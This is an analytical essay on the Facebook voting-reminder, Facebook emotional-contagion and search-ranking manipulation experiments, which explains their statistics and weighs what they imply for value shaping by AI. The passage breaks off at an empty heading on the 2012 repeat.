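# Facebook and Search-Ranking Influence Experiments as Precedents for Value Shaping by AI

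## The three experiments and how to read their numbers

Between 2010 and 2014, researchers tested in three projects whether a large internet company could change what its users do, feel or choose. The first showed a reminder to vote to about 60 million Facebook users on an election day. The second showed nearly 700,000 Facebook users fewer positive or fewer negative posts for a week. The third was a set of studies in which volunteers read about political candidates on a search engine with slanted results. All three reported an effect, and writers on artificial intelligence now cite them as precedents, reasoning that if a news feed or a list of links can influence people, an AI assistant with as many users presumably can too. Their value as precedents depends on who took part, what the researchers changed and what they measured.

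### What the researchers did

The voting experiment took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, and included every US Facebook user aged 18 or over who opened the site that day. Researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and Facebook ran it, and Bond, Fariss and colleagues published the results in 2012 as *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. About 60 million people saw a box at the top of their News Feed, Facebook's ranked list of friends' posts. The box urged them to vote, linked to a guide to polling places, and showed an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 people saw the box without the faces, and 613,000 saw no box. The researchers counted clicks on the button and the link, then checked real turnout by matching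 6.3 million users to public voting records.

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested for emotional contagion, the passing of an emotion from one person to another through exposure to its expression. Kramer worked at Facebook and was also an author of the voting paper; Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. Facebook withheld posts containing a positive word from some users and posts containing a negative word from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of any one viewing of the feed, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Comparison groups had a similar share of posts withheld at random. The researchers measured the percentage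 of positive and negative words in the users' own status updates. Nobody asked the users how they felt or whether they would take part, and the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, later published doubts about consent in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

The search studies came from the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. SEME is a shift in opinion or voting preference caused by search results ranked to favour one side. Participants named the candidate they would vote for, spent some minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then chose again. Everyone in an experiment got the same results and web pages, and only the order differed. The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people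 each, and used the 2010 Australian election. The fourth used the same election with 2,100 Americans online. The researchers recruited 2,150 voters in India for the fifth, during the 2014 national election, and ranked the results to favour one of the three main candidates.

### One message, a million people

Suppose an app has a million users and shows a randomly chosen half of them a message asking them to vote. Turnout is 40.4% among people who saw the message and 40.0% among those who didn't. Because the halves were chosen at random, they should be alike in every other respect, so the gap in turnout is the *treatment effect*, the average difference in outcome between people who get an intervention and comparable people who don't.

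The gap is 0.4 *percentage points*, which is the difference between the two percentages. It is also a rise of 1 *per cent*, because 0.4 is a hundredth of 40. Both figures are correct, but the papers do not all use the same one. Bond and colleagues describe users who saw friends' faces as 2.08% more likely to click the "I Voted" button, when 17.96% clicked without the faces and 20.04% with them. That is a rise of 2.08 points, or nearly 12% as a proportion. Epstein and Robertson report a proportional rise. Their main measure, *vote manipulation power* (VMP), is the percentage increase, after the search, in the number of people across all the biased groups who backed the candidate their ranking favoured. If that number goes from 100 to 120 out of 250, the VMP is 20%, although support has risen by only 8 points. A VMP of 37% and a turnout effect of 0.39% are therefore different kinds of number,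 and comparing them directly exaggerates the difference between them.

If the app ran its experiment again, chance would sort people differently and the gap would come out a little higher or lower. The *standard error* measures how much. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where each p is the share of a group that voted and each n is the size of the group. With half a million people on each side it comes to about 0.1 points. A *95% confidence interval* spans roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Over many repeats, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the true effect. Zero lies outside this one, and researchers would call the result statistically significant.

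If the app had only a thousand users, the message would work exactly as well, but the standard error would be about 3 points. The interval would run from roughly 6 points below zero to more than 6 above, too wide to distinguish the effect from zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so having a thousand times as many people makes it about 32 times smaller. This is how a very large experiment can find a very small effect. Bond and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of online appeals to vote may have found no effect because their samples were too small.

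A large total doesn't guarantee a precise estimate, though, because the size of the smaller group limits precision. If the app showed its message to 990,000 people and withheld it from 10,000, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, and the same effect would be too small to distinguish from chance. The Facebook voting experiment reached 61 million people, but its groups were also very unequal. About 98% of users got the message with faces, so the precision of any comparison with no message depends mainly on the 613,000 who saw none. The turnout comparison uses even fewer people, since the researchers matched only about one user in ten to a voting record. If that rate held in the no-message group, some 63,000 people remain. The reported standard error for turnout is 0.17 points, larger than in the first version of the invented experiment, which had a sixtieth of the users.

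*Cohen's d* measures the size of an effect, not the precision of the estimate. It divides the effect by the outcome's standard deviation (its spread among people), so outcomes in different units, such as votes and words, can be compared. In the invented case the standard deviation is about 49 points, so d is 0.008. By convention a d of 0.2 is small, and this is about 25 times smaller. Yet 0.4% of half a million people is 2,000 extra voters. Both figures describe the effect of the same message, and much of the dispute over these experiments is about which one should matter. The largest d in the emotional contagion study was 0.02.

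In real experiments, some people never look at the message they are sent. If a fifth of the app's half million did not open it that day, an effect of 0.4 points across the whole group would mean 0.5 points among those who saw it. The 0.4 is the *intent-to-treat effect*, which counts everyone assigned to the message, whether or not they saw it. Bond and colleagues describe all their effects this way, because some users had already voted by absentee ballot and others logged in too late to vote. Recipients may also influence their friends. If a recipient takes a friend from the no-message half along to the polling station, the message has caused an extra vote, but that vote narrows the measured gap between the halves. This is *spillover*, the effect of an intervention on people connected to those who received it. The voting researchers looked for spillover by comparing the friends of people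 who had seen the message with the friends of people who had not.

### A working product and a mock search engine

Facebook changed a product that people were already using for their own reasons. Epstein and Robertson built a mock search engine and recruited participants through advertisements, paying them $25 each in San Diego and $1 online. These participants knew they were in a study. In the first four experiments, they judged two Australian politicians they had barely heard of, chosen so that participants would be truly undecided. San Diego participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at an average of 1.4 on a ten-point scale. The Indian experiment was much more realistic, because it took place during a campaign and participants knew the candidates well, but it still used the mock search engine and recruited volunteers.

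*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts research on manipulation along similar lines, by whether the system is deployed or simulated and whether the people it acts on are real or simulated. Both Facebook studies used a deployed system and real people, while the search studies used a simulated system and real people. The Facebook results are therefore more lifelike, but they are harder to check by *replication*, a new study that repeats an earlier one to see whether its result recurs. Anyone with a modest budget can build a mock search engine and attempt a replication. Repeating either Facebook experiment as it was done would take Facebook's cooperation, and outsiders seldom get access to a deployed system whose owner has little to gain from a finding of manipulation.

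The three experiments' outcomes differ as much as their settings. The voting experiment measured turnout, an act that public records confirm. The emotion experiment used the words in people's posts as a proxy for mood, though a person can write fewer cheerful words without being any less cheerful. The search-ranking experiment measured which candidate people said they preferred, a choice that had no consequences and that they made minutes after reading material meant to sway them.

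### From acts, moods and choices to values

None of these outcomes is a value. *Value shaping* is a lasting change in what people care about or think is right, rather than in a single act, mood or choice. A study can show that a change lasted without showing that it was a change in values, and vice versa.

The first part concerns whether a value or only an attitude changes. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) follows a standard account in psychology that defines values as goals that hold across situations and an attitude as being about one particular thing. Preferring Julia Gillard to Tony Abbott is an attitude, whereas caring more about security than about freedom is a value that would show up in many choices besides a vote. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) offers a finer scale with four layers: wants of the moment, practical goals, commitments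 bound up with identity, and abstract values. On this scale, clicking a button because friends have clicked it is far from an abstract value.

The second part is duration. A person's ranking of values usually shifts over years, whereas the priorities active during a single decision change easily. Rahman and colleagues found a short-term change of this kind. They had 200 US adults give advice on other people's dilemmas. Most first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest first read a fixed AI-written text. On a values questionnaire afterward, the conversation groups put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones (d between 0.37 and 0.51). The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI. The study did measure values, but the change was too brief to count as value shaping.

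Doing something might lead a person to value it. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people come to prize an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak. Someone who votes because of a Facebook prompt might likewise come to care more about voting. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the experiment measured voting in one election, not whether people came to value it more.

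People who worry about AI and values still cite the experiments, mostly because of the arrangement, in which one company can reach millions of people by changing one setting in its software. Kanwal and Tran use the emotional contagion study as evidence that platforms run by algorithms already influence whole populations. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) calls it a "striking example" of how such systems manipulate. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a later paper on how biased online content shifts votes, connects alarm about the power of a few technology companies with the arrival of ChatGPT. Research on chatbots makes the same argument about scale. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 people and argued that with billions of users "even subtle effects" could add up to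 large ones. AI developers accept the premise too. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, warns that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society".

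## Three views of what the experiments prove

Writers who cite the voting, emotion and search experiments disagree about what the experiments prove. Some think a company has great power if it can influence a whole population even slightly. Others think this alarm is exaggerated. A third group objects to hidden influence even when it has almost no effect. Each view rests on several premises, and the experiments support only some of them.

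### Small effects on a whole population

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, made the best-known case for alarm in his 2014 New Republic article, *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. Zittrain imagines a close election in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, privately favours one candidate. Facebook shows tens of millions of users a reminder to vote, as it did in 2010. The users who got no reminder in 2010 were chosen at random, but in Zittrain's scenario Facebook infers people's politics from what they have "liked" and withholds the reminder from those likely to support the other candidate. Turnout rises slightly on one side only, and this flips the result without anyone having read anything false or changed their mind about a candidate.

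*Digital gerrymandering* is Zittrain's term for a platform distributing information selectively to serve its ideological agenda, instead of showing users what they would find most relevant. The name comes from the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Zittrain's definition in the Harvard Law Review, which Paste's *Digital Gerrymandering and the Dangerous Influence of the Internet on Politics* quotes, is wider. It covers a platform that selects information "to meet its agenda rather than to serve its users", which would include a commercial agenda as well as a political one.

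Epstein and Robertson cite this scenario and add their own. They argue that a selective reminder would suit a company trying to get a campaign's supporters to the polls, while a slanted search ranking would suit one trying to win over undecided voters.

1. By changing one setting, a platform can slightly change what a very large number of people do.
2. The platform knows enough about its users to make the change only where it helps one side.
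3. Users cannot notice, because they don't know what an unaltered feed or ranking would have looked like.
4. Rivals cannot answer, because they have no comparable channel to the same people.
5. Many elections are close enough for a small change to decide them.

Conclusion: whoever controls such a platform can decide some elections, and can do it without anyone finding out.

The experiments bear mainly on the claim that one setting can influence many people. Zittrain cites the voting researchers' estimate that Facebook's message led to about 340,000 extra votes, and compares it with the 537 votes by which George W. Bush won Florida in 2000. But those researchers assigned the message at random, so they did not test what happens when a company withholds it from one party's supporters.

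Some later evidence suggests that the two sides of an electorate can respond differently. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested an $8.9 million programme of social media advertising for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump, which ran for eight months before the 2020 US election. They found no average change in turnout, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.2) among people a model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell among those it classed as leaning towards Trump. The estimated rise is weak evidence because it is only two standard errors from zero, but this is the kind of lopsided change Zittrain describes.

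Zittrain's most original claim is that users cannot notice when a company adjusts their news feeds or search results. When Google blacked out the logo on its home page in January 2012 to protest against a copyright bill, everyone who opened the page could see it. Users who objected could complain or go elsewhere, and Zittrain regards the threat of their leaving as the main safeguard against abuse. But feeds and search results "have no baseline", so a company can change them without provoking the same reaction. In the election scenario, the people with most cause to complain are those who never got the reminder, and they may not know it existed. Users have also agreed to terms that let the company arrange their feeds as it likes.

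Epstein and Robertson think regulators would be little better than ordinary users at catching slanted search rankings. A search company could send slanted rankings only to undecided voters, so that a regulator's own searches came out balanced. It could also blame any slant that was discovered on the normal workings of its algorithm. Epstein has since tried to build the missing baseline. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a system that records what appears on the computers of more than 13,000 registered voters. If it works, a determined outsider can detect some of the slant that an ordinary user can't.

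Epstein also told the senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. His laboratory studies estimate how far a ranking could move people, and the monitoring records what people saw, but neither measures whether votes changed. Zittrain claims only that a company would have the means.

A candidate can answer an opponent's television advertisement by buying another, but a candidate whom a search engine ranks unfavourably has no second search engine of the same reach to turn to. Epstein and Robertson compare this to a country where Fox News is the only television network. They cite DellaVigna and Kaplan, who found that conservative votes increased where Fox News entered a local market, but increased less where the market was more competitive. This gives some support to the idea that competition dilutes the influence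 of a biased source. Rivals do have some ways to respond. Companies already spend more than $20 billion a year, by Epstein and Robertson's own figure, trying to raise their pages in search results, and a disfavoured candidate can still advertise, canvass and appear on the news. But the candidate can't reply on the results page itself while an undecided voter is looking at it.

### The case that the power is overstated

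Sceptics accept that the researchers measured something. They doubt that it amounts to much outside the experiment.

1. The effects on real users were tiny, and the estimate for turnout was not far from what chance could produce.
2. The large effects came from hypothetical choices, which cost the participants nothing.
3. Real voters have party loyalties, prior knowledge and other sources of information, all of which weaken any single message.
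4. When campaigns try to persuade real voters shortly before a general election, they almost always fail.

Conclusion: the experiments do not show that a platform can decide how a population votes, still less what it values.

The objection that the results may be due to chance applies best to the voting experiment. Its estimated turnout increase of 0.39 points is compatible with a true effect anywhere from almost zero to nearly double that. The search experiments found far larger effects, but the objection to them is that they were unrealistic. The shift in preferences was much smaller in India, where participants knew the candidates.

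*Can Search Results Swing an Election?*, a short comment on the India experiment from the think tank Brookings, gives several reasons for caution. It says that Epstein and Robertson assume an equally strong effect on every undecided voter. This is only partly fair, because they report large differences between groups, but they do use a single average when they estimate which elections a search engine could swing. It also says that many voters don't use search engines to read about candidates. This is a fair objection, since Epstein and Robertson's estimate counts everyone with internet access. Both objections reduce the number of votes at stake without showing that the effect is absent. Brookings also remarks that media bias is not new, but the comparison with a single television network is a reasonable reply.

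Much better evidence for the sceptics comes from Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They pooled 40 field experiments in which American campaigns had tried to win votes by post, phone, doorstep visits or advertising, and added nine studies of their own. Their best guess is that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They think the earlier research could support at most one in 175.

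Their own studies address the objection that voters may not notice campaign messages. In the randomised ones, a canvassing organisation first enrolled voters in an online survey that asked about many subjects. Canvassers later visited their homes and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one, and a follow-up survey asked the voters how they would vote. The comparison included only people who answered the door, so everyone in the political group had met a canvasser in person. Across all nine studies, the average effect was again zero.

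Kalla and Broockman's explanation for the failure is that late in a campaign, most voters have already heard the arguments they care to hear, and most choose by party label. Campaign contact did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where no party label separates the options. It also changed preferences months before a general election when researchers measured them right after the contact, but the effect faded before election day.

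The San Diego search experiments had nearly every feature that makes persuasion easy, including unfamiliar candidates and no opposing campaign. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tested the role of prior knowledge more directly, showing 291 political messages to 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign. It found that information changed people's views more when they knew less about the candidate, and that messages with more information were more persuasive. Given these findings, one would expect large effects on American volunteers judging Australian politicians, but those effects are a poor guide to a contest between two famous candidates.

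Other recent work mostly reaches similar conclusions. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, concluded that sizeable persuasive effects are very unlikely in real elections. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, studied nearly 63,000 volunteers. They had political advertisements removed from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook users who kept the advertisements saw an average of 23 a week. Removing them made no detectable difference to turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or feelings about the candidates.

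But that experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in 2010. Allcott and colleagues chose a Facebook sample large enough to detect a change of 1.5 percentage points in self-reported turnout, nearly four times the 2010 effect. (The largest turnout effect their results allow is presumably 0.69 percentage points. They print it as "0.0069 percentage points", but elsewhere they convert a similar decimal, 0.0049, into 0.49 points.) Most presidential advertisements also went to the party's own supporters, and only about a quarter were meant to persuade. Taking away the whole platform had more effect. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports that people who lost access took less part in politics, mainly online, and that those who lost Facebook knew less about general news.

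The findings on persuasion also leave three gaps that matter for platforms. First, they do not cover turnout, which Kalla and Broockman agree campaigns can raise, so they have little bearing on Zittrain's scenario. Second, they do not cover the media environment. Kalla and Broockman's explanation depends on voters having already heard both sides elsewhere, and a search engine that favoured one candidate would interfere with that. Third, there are exceptions. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing organisation ran early experiments to find persuadable groups and then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. Few organisations can run such tests as cheaply or as often as a large platform.

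### Hidden influence as a wrong in itself

A person can accept all of this and still object to what the companies did or could do.

1. People are entitled to judge for themselves any attempt to change what they do, feel or choose.
2. They can exercise that right only if they can see the attempt, refuse it and contest it.
3. A platform can alter feeds and rankings in ways that prevent all three.
4. The wrong lies in taking away the chance to judge, so it does not depend on whether the attempt succeeds.

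Conclusion: a platform that secretly steers its users for its own ends wrongs them, even if the effect is tiny or nil.

Few dispute how much platforms hide. Ochigame and Holston observe in *Filtering Dissent* that platforms rarely tell users how they filter posts, and even more rarely let them control the filter. Epstein and Robertson add that people who don't notice an influence tend to believe they made up their own minds. Such people have no reason to discount what they read or to complain about it.

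Noticing the influence might not weaken it, however. In Epstein and Robertson's large American experiment, the few participants who noticed the slanted ranking moved towards the favoured candidate at least as far as the rest. A defender of this argument can reply that those participants still had the chance to resist. But if the result is right, a warning label could satisfy the demand for openness without reducing the effect on votes.

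The argument does not apply equally to the three experiments. Users could see Facebook's reminder to vote and ignore it, and only its absence from some feeds was hidden. The search participants had volunteered, although nobody told them beforehand that the ranking was slanted. The argument is strongest against the emotion study, which had the least to do with power over elections. Its users could not see the change or refuse it, which helps explain the public controversy that followed.

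The argument's main difficulty is telling wrongful steering from ordinary selection. Every feed has to be in some order, newspaper editors also choose what goes at the top, and nobody asks readers to approve each choice. Zittrain concedes that no platform promises to be neutral and questions what neutrality would mean in practice.

### The information fiduciary

Zittrain distinguishes them by purpose. A *fiduciary* is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, used the idea in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) to explain how the law might protect people's privacy online without violating the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive things about people and may not use that information for outside purposes. He asks whether some online businesses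 should have the same obligation, given how much people have to trust them.

Zittrain adapts this to feeds and rankings. An *information fiduciary* might have to automatically record each new use of a person's data, and let users switch to a feed or search results that didn't use it. Above all, it would promise never to personalise content to serve its own ideological goals. Two users could still see different results because of their politics, as long as the company was trying to give each what they wanted. Zittrain compares this to an investment adviser who recommends shares to a reckless client and bonds to a cautious one.

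This remedy suits the objection to hidden influence because a fiduciary can break a duty of loyalty without doing measurable harm, so a court would not need to know how many votes a company had moved. The switch would also provide part of the missing baseline. In the election scenario, a user could turn personalisation off and see the reminder appear. But the switch would not reveal a slant that the company applied to everyone's ranking.

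Zittrain opposes a law directly banning digital gerrymandering. In the United States, companies that select and arrange content have a First Amendment right to present it as they see fit. A ban would put the government in charge of how people receive information that nobody says is false, which Zittrain thinks is likely to cause problems. Zittrain notes that US regulators forbade subliminal messages in television advertising in 1974, but broadcasters had accepted a duty to be even-handed in return for licences to use the public airwaves. To give online audiences similar protection without restricting speech, Zittrain suggests a voluntary scheme with tax breaks or legal immunities for companies that join. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, goes further and argues that governments could constitutionally treat social media companies as information fiduciaries if they designed the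 rules properly.

Companies may not volunteer to become information fiduciaries. Brookings' *Facebook, Elections, & Ethics* calls the proposal "a big ask" for businesses that owe their success to secret algorithms. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, explains in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books that Balkin and Zittrain later proposed a federal law under which companies could choose to become fiduciaries. In the main scholarly reply, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen doubt that a company can be loyal to its users while it profits from watching them, and they think the proposal distracts from the market dominance of a few firms.

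A test of purpose would also miss accidental bias. Epstein and Robertson worry that a search algorithm could favour one candidate without anyone intending it, because popular pages rise in the rankings and then win more support. The company would have kept its promise, but its users would be no more able to see or contest the bias than if an executive had ordered it.

### Which views conflict

A person can both worry about power and object to secrecy, as Zittrain does. He describes digital gerrymandering as a betrayal of users' trust as well as a threat to elections. Someone who doubts the effects can also object to the secrecy, because Facebook altered people's feeds for the emotion study without asking them, whether or not this changed anyone's mood.

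The real conflict, between those who think the power is great and those who think it is overstated, is narrower than it looks. Zittrain's scenario works through turnout, while the evidence of failure in general elections concerns persuasion. One can believe both that a platform could swing a very close election by reminding only one side to vote and that it could hardly change anyone's choice between two well-known candidates. On the evidence so far, this mixed position is easier to defend than either side's full conclusion.

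The experiments are awkward precedents for value shaping. A reminder to vote helps people act on preferences they already have. Persuasion comes closer to changing what people care about, but its effects on real voters have been the hardest to find.

Four questions remain between the three views:

- **Is each effect real?** If the original results don't hold up, the argument from power loses its starting point. The objection to secrecy survives.
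- **Do small effects add up?** Two people can accept the same estimate and disagree about this, because one is thinking of the average voter and the other of the winning margin.
- **Did the researchers owe people a request for consent?** Those who object to hidden influence say yes, whatever the size of the effect. Others think that a small enough risk, or the fact that companies adjust their products all the time, changes the answer.
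- **Do the results carry over to AI?** Zittrain was already worried in 2014 about "inscrutable, artificial-intelligence-driven processes" that shape people's views. But an assistant that writes its own answers differs from a feed or a ranking, and an argument about how many people it can move needs evidence from assistants themselves. The argument about secrecy needs only to show that users cannot see, refuse or contest what the assistant is doing.

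## Did one Facebook message bring people to the polls?

Of the three experiments, the 2010 voting message has the strongest evidence of an effect outside Facebook, because the researchers checked its effect against official records of who voted. It probably raised turnout a little among people who saw it. The figure writers usually quote, 340,000 extra votes, is much less certain because more than four-fifths of it comes from an estimate of how recipients influenced their friends.

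### The effect on people who saw the message

Facebook had posted election reminders before. According to National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook*, the project grew out of a 2010 conference where James Fowler, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and Cameron Marlow, a sociologist at Facebook, spoke. They added two comparison groups to the usual reminder. Facebook wanted as many people as possible to vote, so it kept these groups small. 60,055,176 users got the reminder with friends' faces, 611,044 got it without the faces, and 613,096 got no reminder. None of them knew they were in an experiment.

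Kiderra (2012) explains in the university's news release, *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout*, that the researchers matched 6.3 million users to voting records using a technique that let them compare turnout between groups without Facebook learning which users had voted. David Nickerson, a political scientist who was not involved, told National Geographic that the matching made the finding hard to interpret, but that the finding was also the best available estimate of how online advertising affects offline behaviour.

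Without the voting records, the experiment would have shown very little about turnout. *Essays in American Political Behavior* (Bond 2013), a doctoral dissertation by the experiment's lead author, gives the counts for matched users who had an "I Voted" button. About half of those who voted never clicked it, and 13% of those who clicked it hadn't voted. (The news release puts the second figure at about 4%, but that is the share of all matched users.) Showing friends' faces raised clicking by about two percentage points and voting by only a fifth as much.

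Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the faces than among users who saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17. If the message had done nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 50 experiments.

The published standard errors are slightly inconsistent. Nearly all the error in the main comparison comes from the small no-message group, so comparing that group with the equally small faceless-message group should give a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 0.24 points. Bond and colleagues report 0.28, which implies an error of 0.20 for the main comparison. The standard formula also gives 0.20 for some 63,000 matched people, about half of whom voted. Bond gives 0.19 in the dissertation. With an error of 0.20, the 95% interval starts almost exactly at zero, so the result is borderline.

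Another comparison helps the researchers' case. Turnout was the same in the faceless-message and no-message groups, and 0.39 points higher among users who saw faces. Pooling the two small groups cuts the standard error to about 0.14 points, which puts the gap nearly three standard errors from zero. This is fairly good evidence that the message with faces affected turnout.

The evidence that the faceless message did nothing is weaker. Its estimated effect was 0.00 points, but the standard error was 0.28, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to +0.55. The faceless message could have worked as well as the full message was estimated to, and the experiment might have missed it. Bond and colleagues conclude that friends' faces made the difference, which is a reasonable reading of the estimates, but it is less clear why faces would matter. People may have felt they ought to do what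 their friends were doing, or, as Bond concedes, the pictures may have made the message easier to notice.

The matched sample was also too small to show whether the message affected some kinds of voters more than others, so Bond could compare subgroups only by their clicks. Adding friends' faces raised "I Voted" clicks nearly four times as much among users aged 50 and over as among those aged 18 to 24. Kiderra writes that the researchers found no difference between self-described liberals and conservatives. But fewer than 1% of users stated their politics on their profiles, so this is weak evidence on whether selective prompting would work equally well for either party.

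### How 0.39 points became 60,000 votes

The researchers estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes among people who saw it, counting only the kind of user whose vote they could check. Applying the 0.39% effect to 60 million users gives about 234,000, roughly four times as many. National Geographic did this with 61 million users and got 238,000.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 election and spelled out the formula, which they say is the same one as in 2010:

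extra votes = effect × matched recipients ÷ share of voter records obtained.

About 6.2 million of the matched users received the message with faces. An effect of 0.39 percentage points on 6.2 million people is about 24,000 votes. But the researchers had voting records from only 13 states, the ones whose public files included the full birth dates needed for matching. These states, among them California, Florida and New York, held about 40% of the country's registered voters. Dividing 24,000 by 0.40 gives 60,000 votes nationwide. This step assumes the message worked as well in the other 37 states.

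The formula leaves out everyone the researchers could not have matched even with records from every state. Someone who is Bob on Facebook and Robert on the electoral roll would not match, nor would someone with a typo in either place. Nationwide, about 15 million recipients would have matched, so the formula treats the effect on the other 45 million as zero. Many of those people presumably weren't registered, and a reminder on election day could do little for them, but the rest were ordinary voters whom the message could also have affected. If the effect was 0.39 points among voters who matched, 60,000 is probably too low an estimate and 234,000 is too high.

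Chance matters more than either assumption. With the published standard error, the same formula gives anything from about 8,000 to 113,000 votes.

### The votes attributed to friends

Facebook users in the experiment had 149 friends on average, many of whom they hardly knew. Bond and colleagues ranked pairs of friends by how often they interacted on the site, and called the top fifth "close friends". The average user had about ten close friends. When the researchers asked some users to name their closest friends in real life, those users tended to name people from the top of this ranking.

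They then compared people whose close friend had received the message with people whose close friend had received nothing. Turnout was 0.224 percentage points higher for each close friend who had received the message. Messages to ordinary friends had no detectable effect. Because Facebook assigned the message at random, recipients' friends were no more interested in politics to begin with than anyone else's, so the usual objection to studies of friends does not apply.

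To estimate the votes gained through friends, the researchers multiplied the effect per friend by the number of friends and applied the same formula. Ten friends at 0.224 points each would make 2.24 points per user, or about 350,000 votes. The published figures are 1.8 points and 282,000 votes, which imply about eight close friends instead of ten. The main text doesn't explain the difference. Adding the 60,000 direct votes gives the well-known total of about 340,000, or 0.14% of the voting-age population.

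On these estimates, the message raised turnout over four times as much by reaching people's friends as by reaching people directly. Fowler told National Geographic that a study of the direct effect alone "would have missed the whole story". Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, was wary of such small effects. He warned that anyone who searches a large dataset for statistical significance can find "all sorts of things" that might not replicate.

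An ordinary standard error would be misleading here, because the pairs of friends overlap. Someone with ten close friends appears in ten pairs, and friends often vote alike anyway. The researchers therefore worked out by simulation how large a gap chance could produce:

1. They kept the friendship network and everyone's actual voting exactly as they were.
2. A computer reassigned the messages to users at random.
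3. They recalculated the gap in turnout between people whose close friends had "received" the message and people whose close friends had not. These imaginary messages could not have influenced anyone, so any gap was due to chance.
4. They repeated this many times and looked at the spread of the gaps.

In 95% of the reshuffles the gap fell between −0.181 and 0.174 points. The real gap of 0.224 lay outside that range.

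Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015), in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*, found a flaw in this test. Reshuffling messages while holding votes fixed assumes that the message affected nobody, including the people who saw it, but the researchers wanted to know whether it affected friends, given that it did affect recipients. Ignoring the direct effect understates how much results vary by chance, so the test raises too many false alarms. In the paper's example, people come in pairs, and every recipient acts on the message but nobody else does. Although nobody influences anyone, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 16% of the time. They say the rate can reach 20%. They propose choosing some people, keeping those people's own messages fixed, and reshuffling only everyone else's.

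The criticism is correct, but it can hardly explain the 2010 result. The message in the example changes every recipient's behaviour, whereas the one in the experiment changed the turnout of perhaps one recipient in 250, so the variation that the test ignored was negligible.

Extrapolating from one friend to eight is a bigger problem. About 98% of users received the message with faces, so practically nobody had close friends who had all gone without it. In effect, the experiment compared people whose friends had all received it with people who had one friend left out. The estimated total assumes that each of the other friends would make the same difference. If the first friend to bring up the election matters most, the true total is higher than the estimate; if several friends have to mention it before anyone acts, the true total could be lower. Aronow, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Spillover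 Effects in Experimental Data*, raise a similar problem about an experiment in Kenya that gave cash to half the households in some villages. They doubt it could directly show what happens when every household gets money.

The cut-off for a close friend also deserves some suspicion. Bond and colleagues call it arbitrary, but when they divided friendships into tenths by how often people interacted, the effect on voting was distinguishable from chance only in the top two tenths, the same two they counted as close. Close friends may really matter more, but the same pattern would appear if the researchers had chosen the cut-off after seeing the results.

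The researchers call what passed between friends *social contagion*, meaning that one person's voting leads another to vote. Aronow and colleagues treat contagion as only one kind of spillover, because a message can reach a recipient's friend without changing what the recipient does. If contagion were the whole explanation, each person the message brought to the polls would have had to lead four or five friends to vote, which seems like a lot.

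Some of the "friend" effect may have come from Facebook showing people more familiar faces, rather than from anything friends said to each other. A fifth of recipients clicked the "I Voted" button, after which their faces could appear in the message their friends saw. Users in the no-message group had no button, so their faces could not appear. Bond and colleagues think in-person conversations account for at least part of the effect, but the experiment could not separate the two explanations.

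The paper's opening summary also says that the message influenced friends of friends. That finding concerns clicks on the button, about a million of which the researchers attribute to friends of friends. They did not find extra votes among them.

### The 2012 repeat

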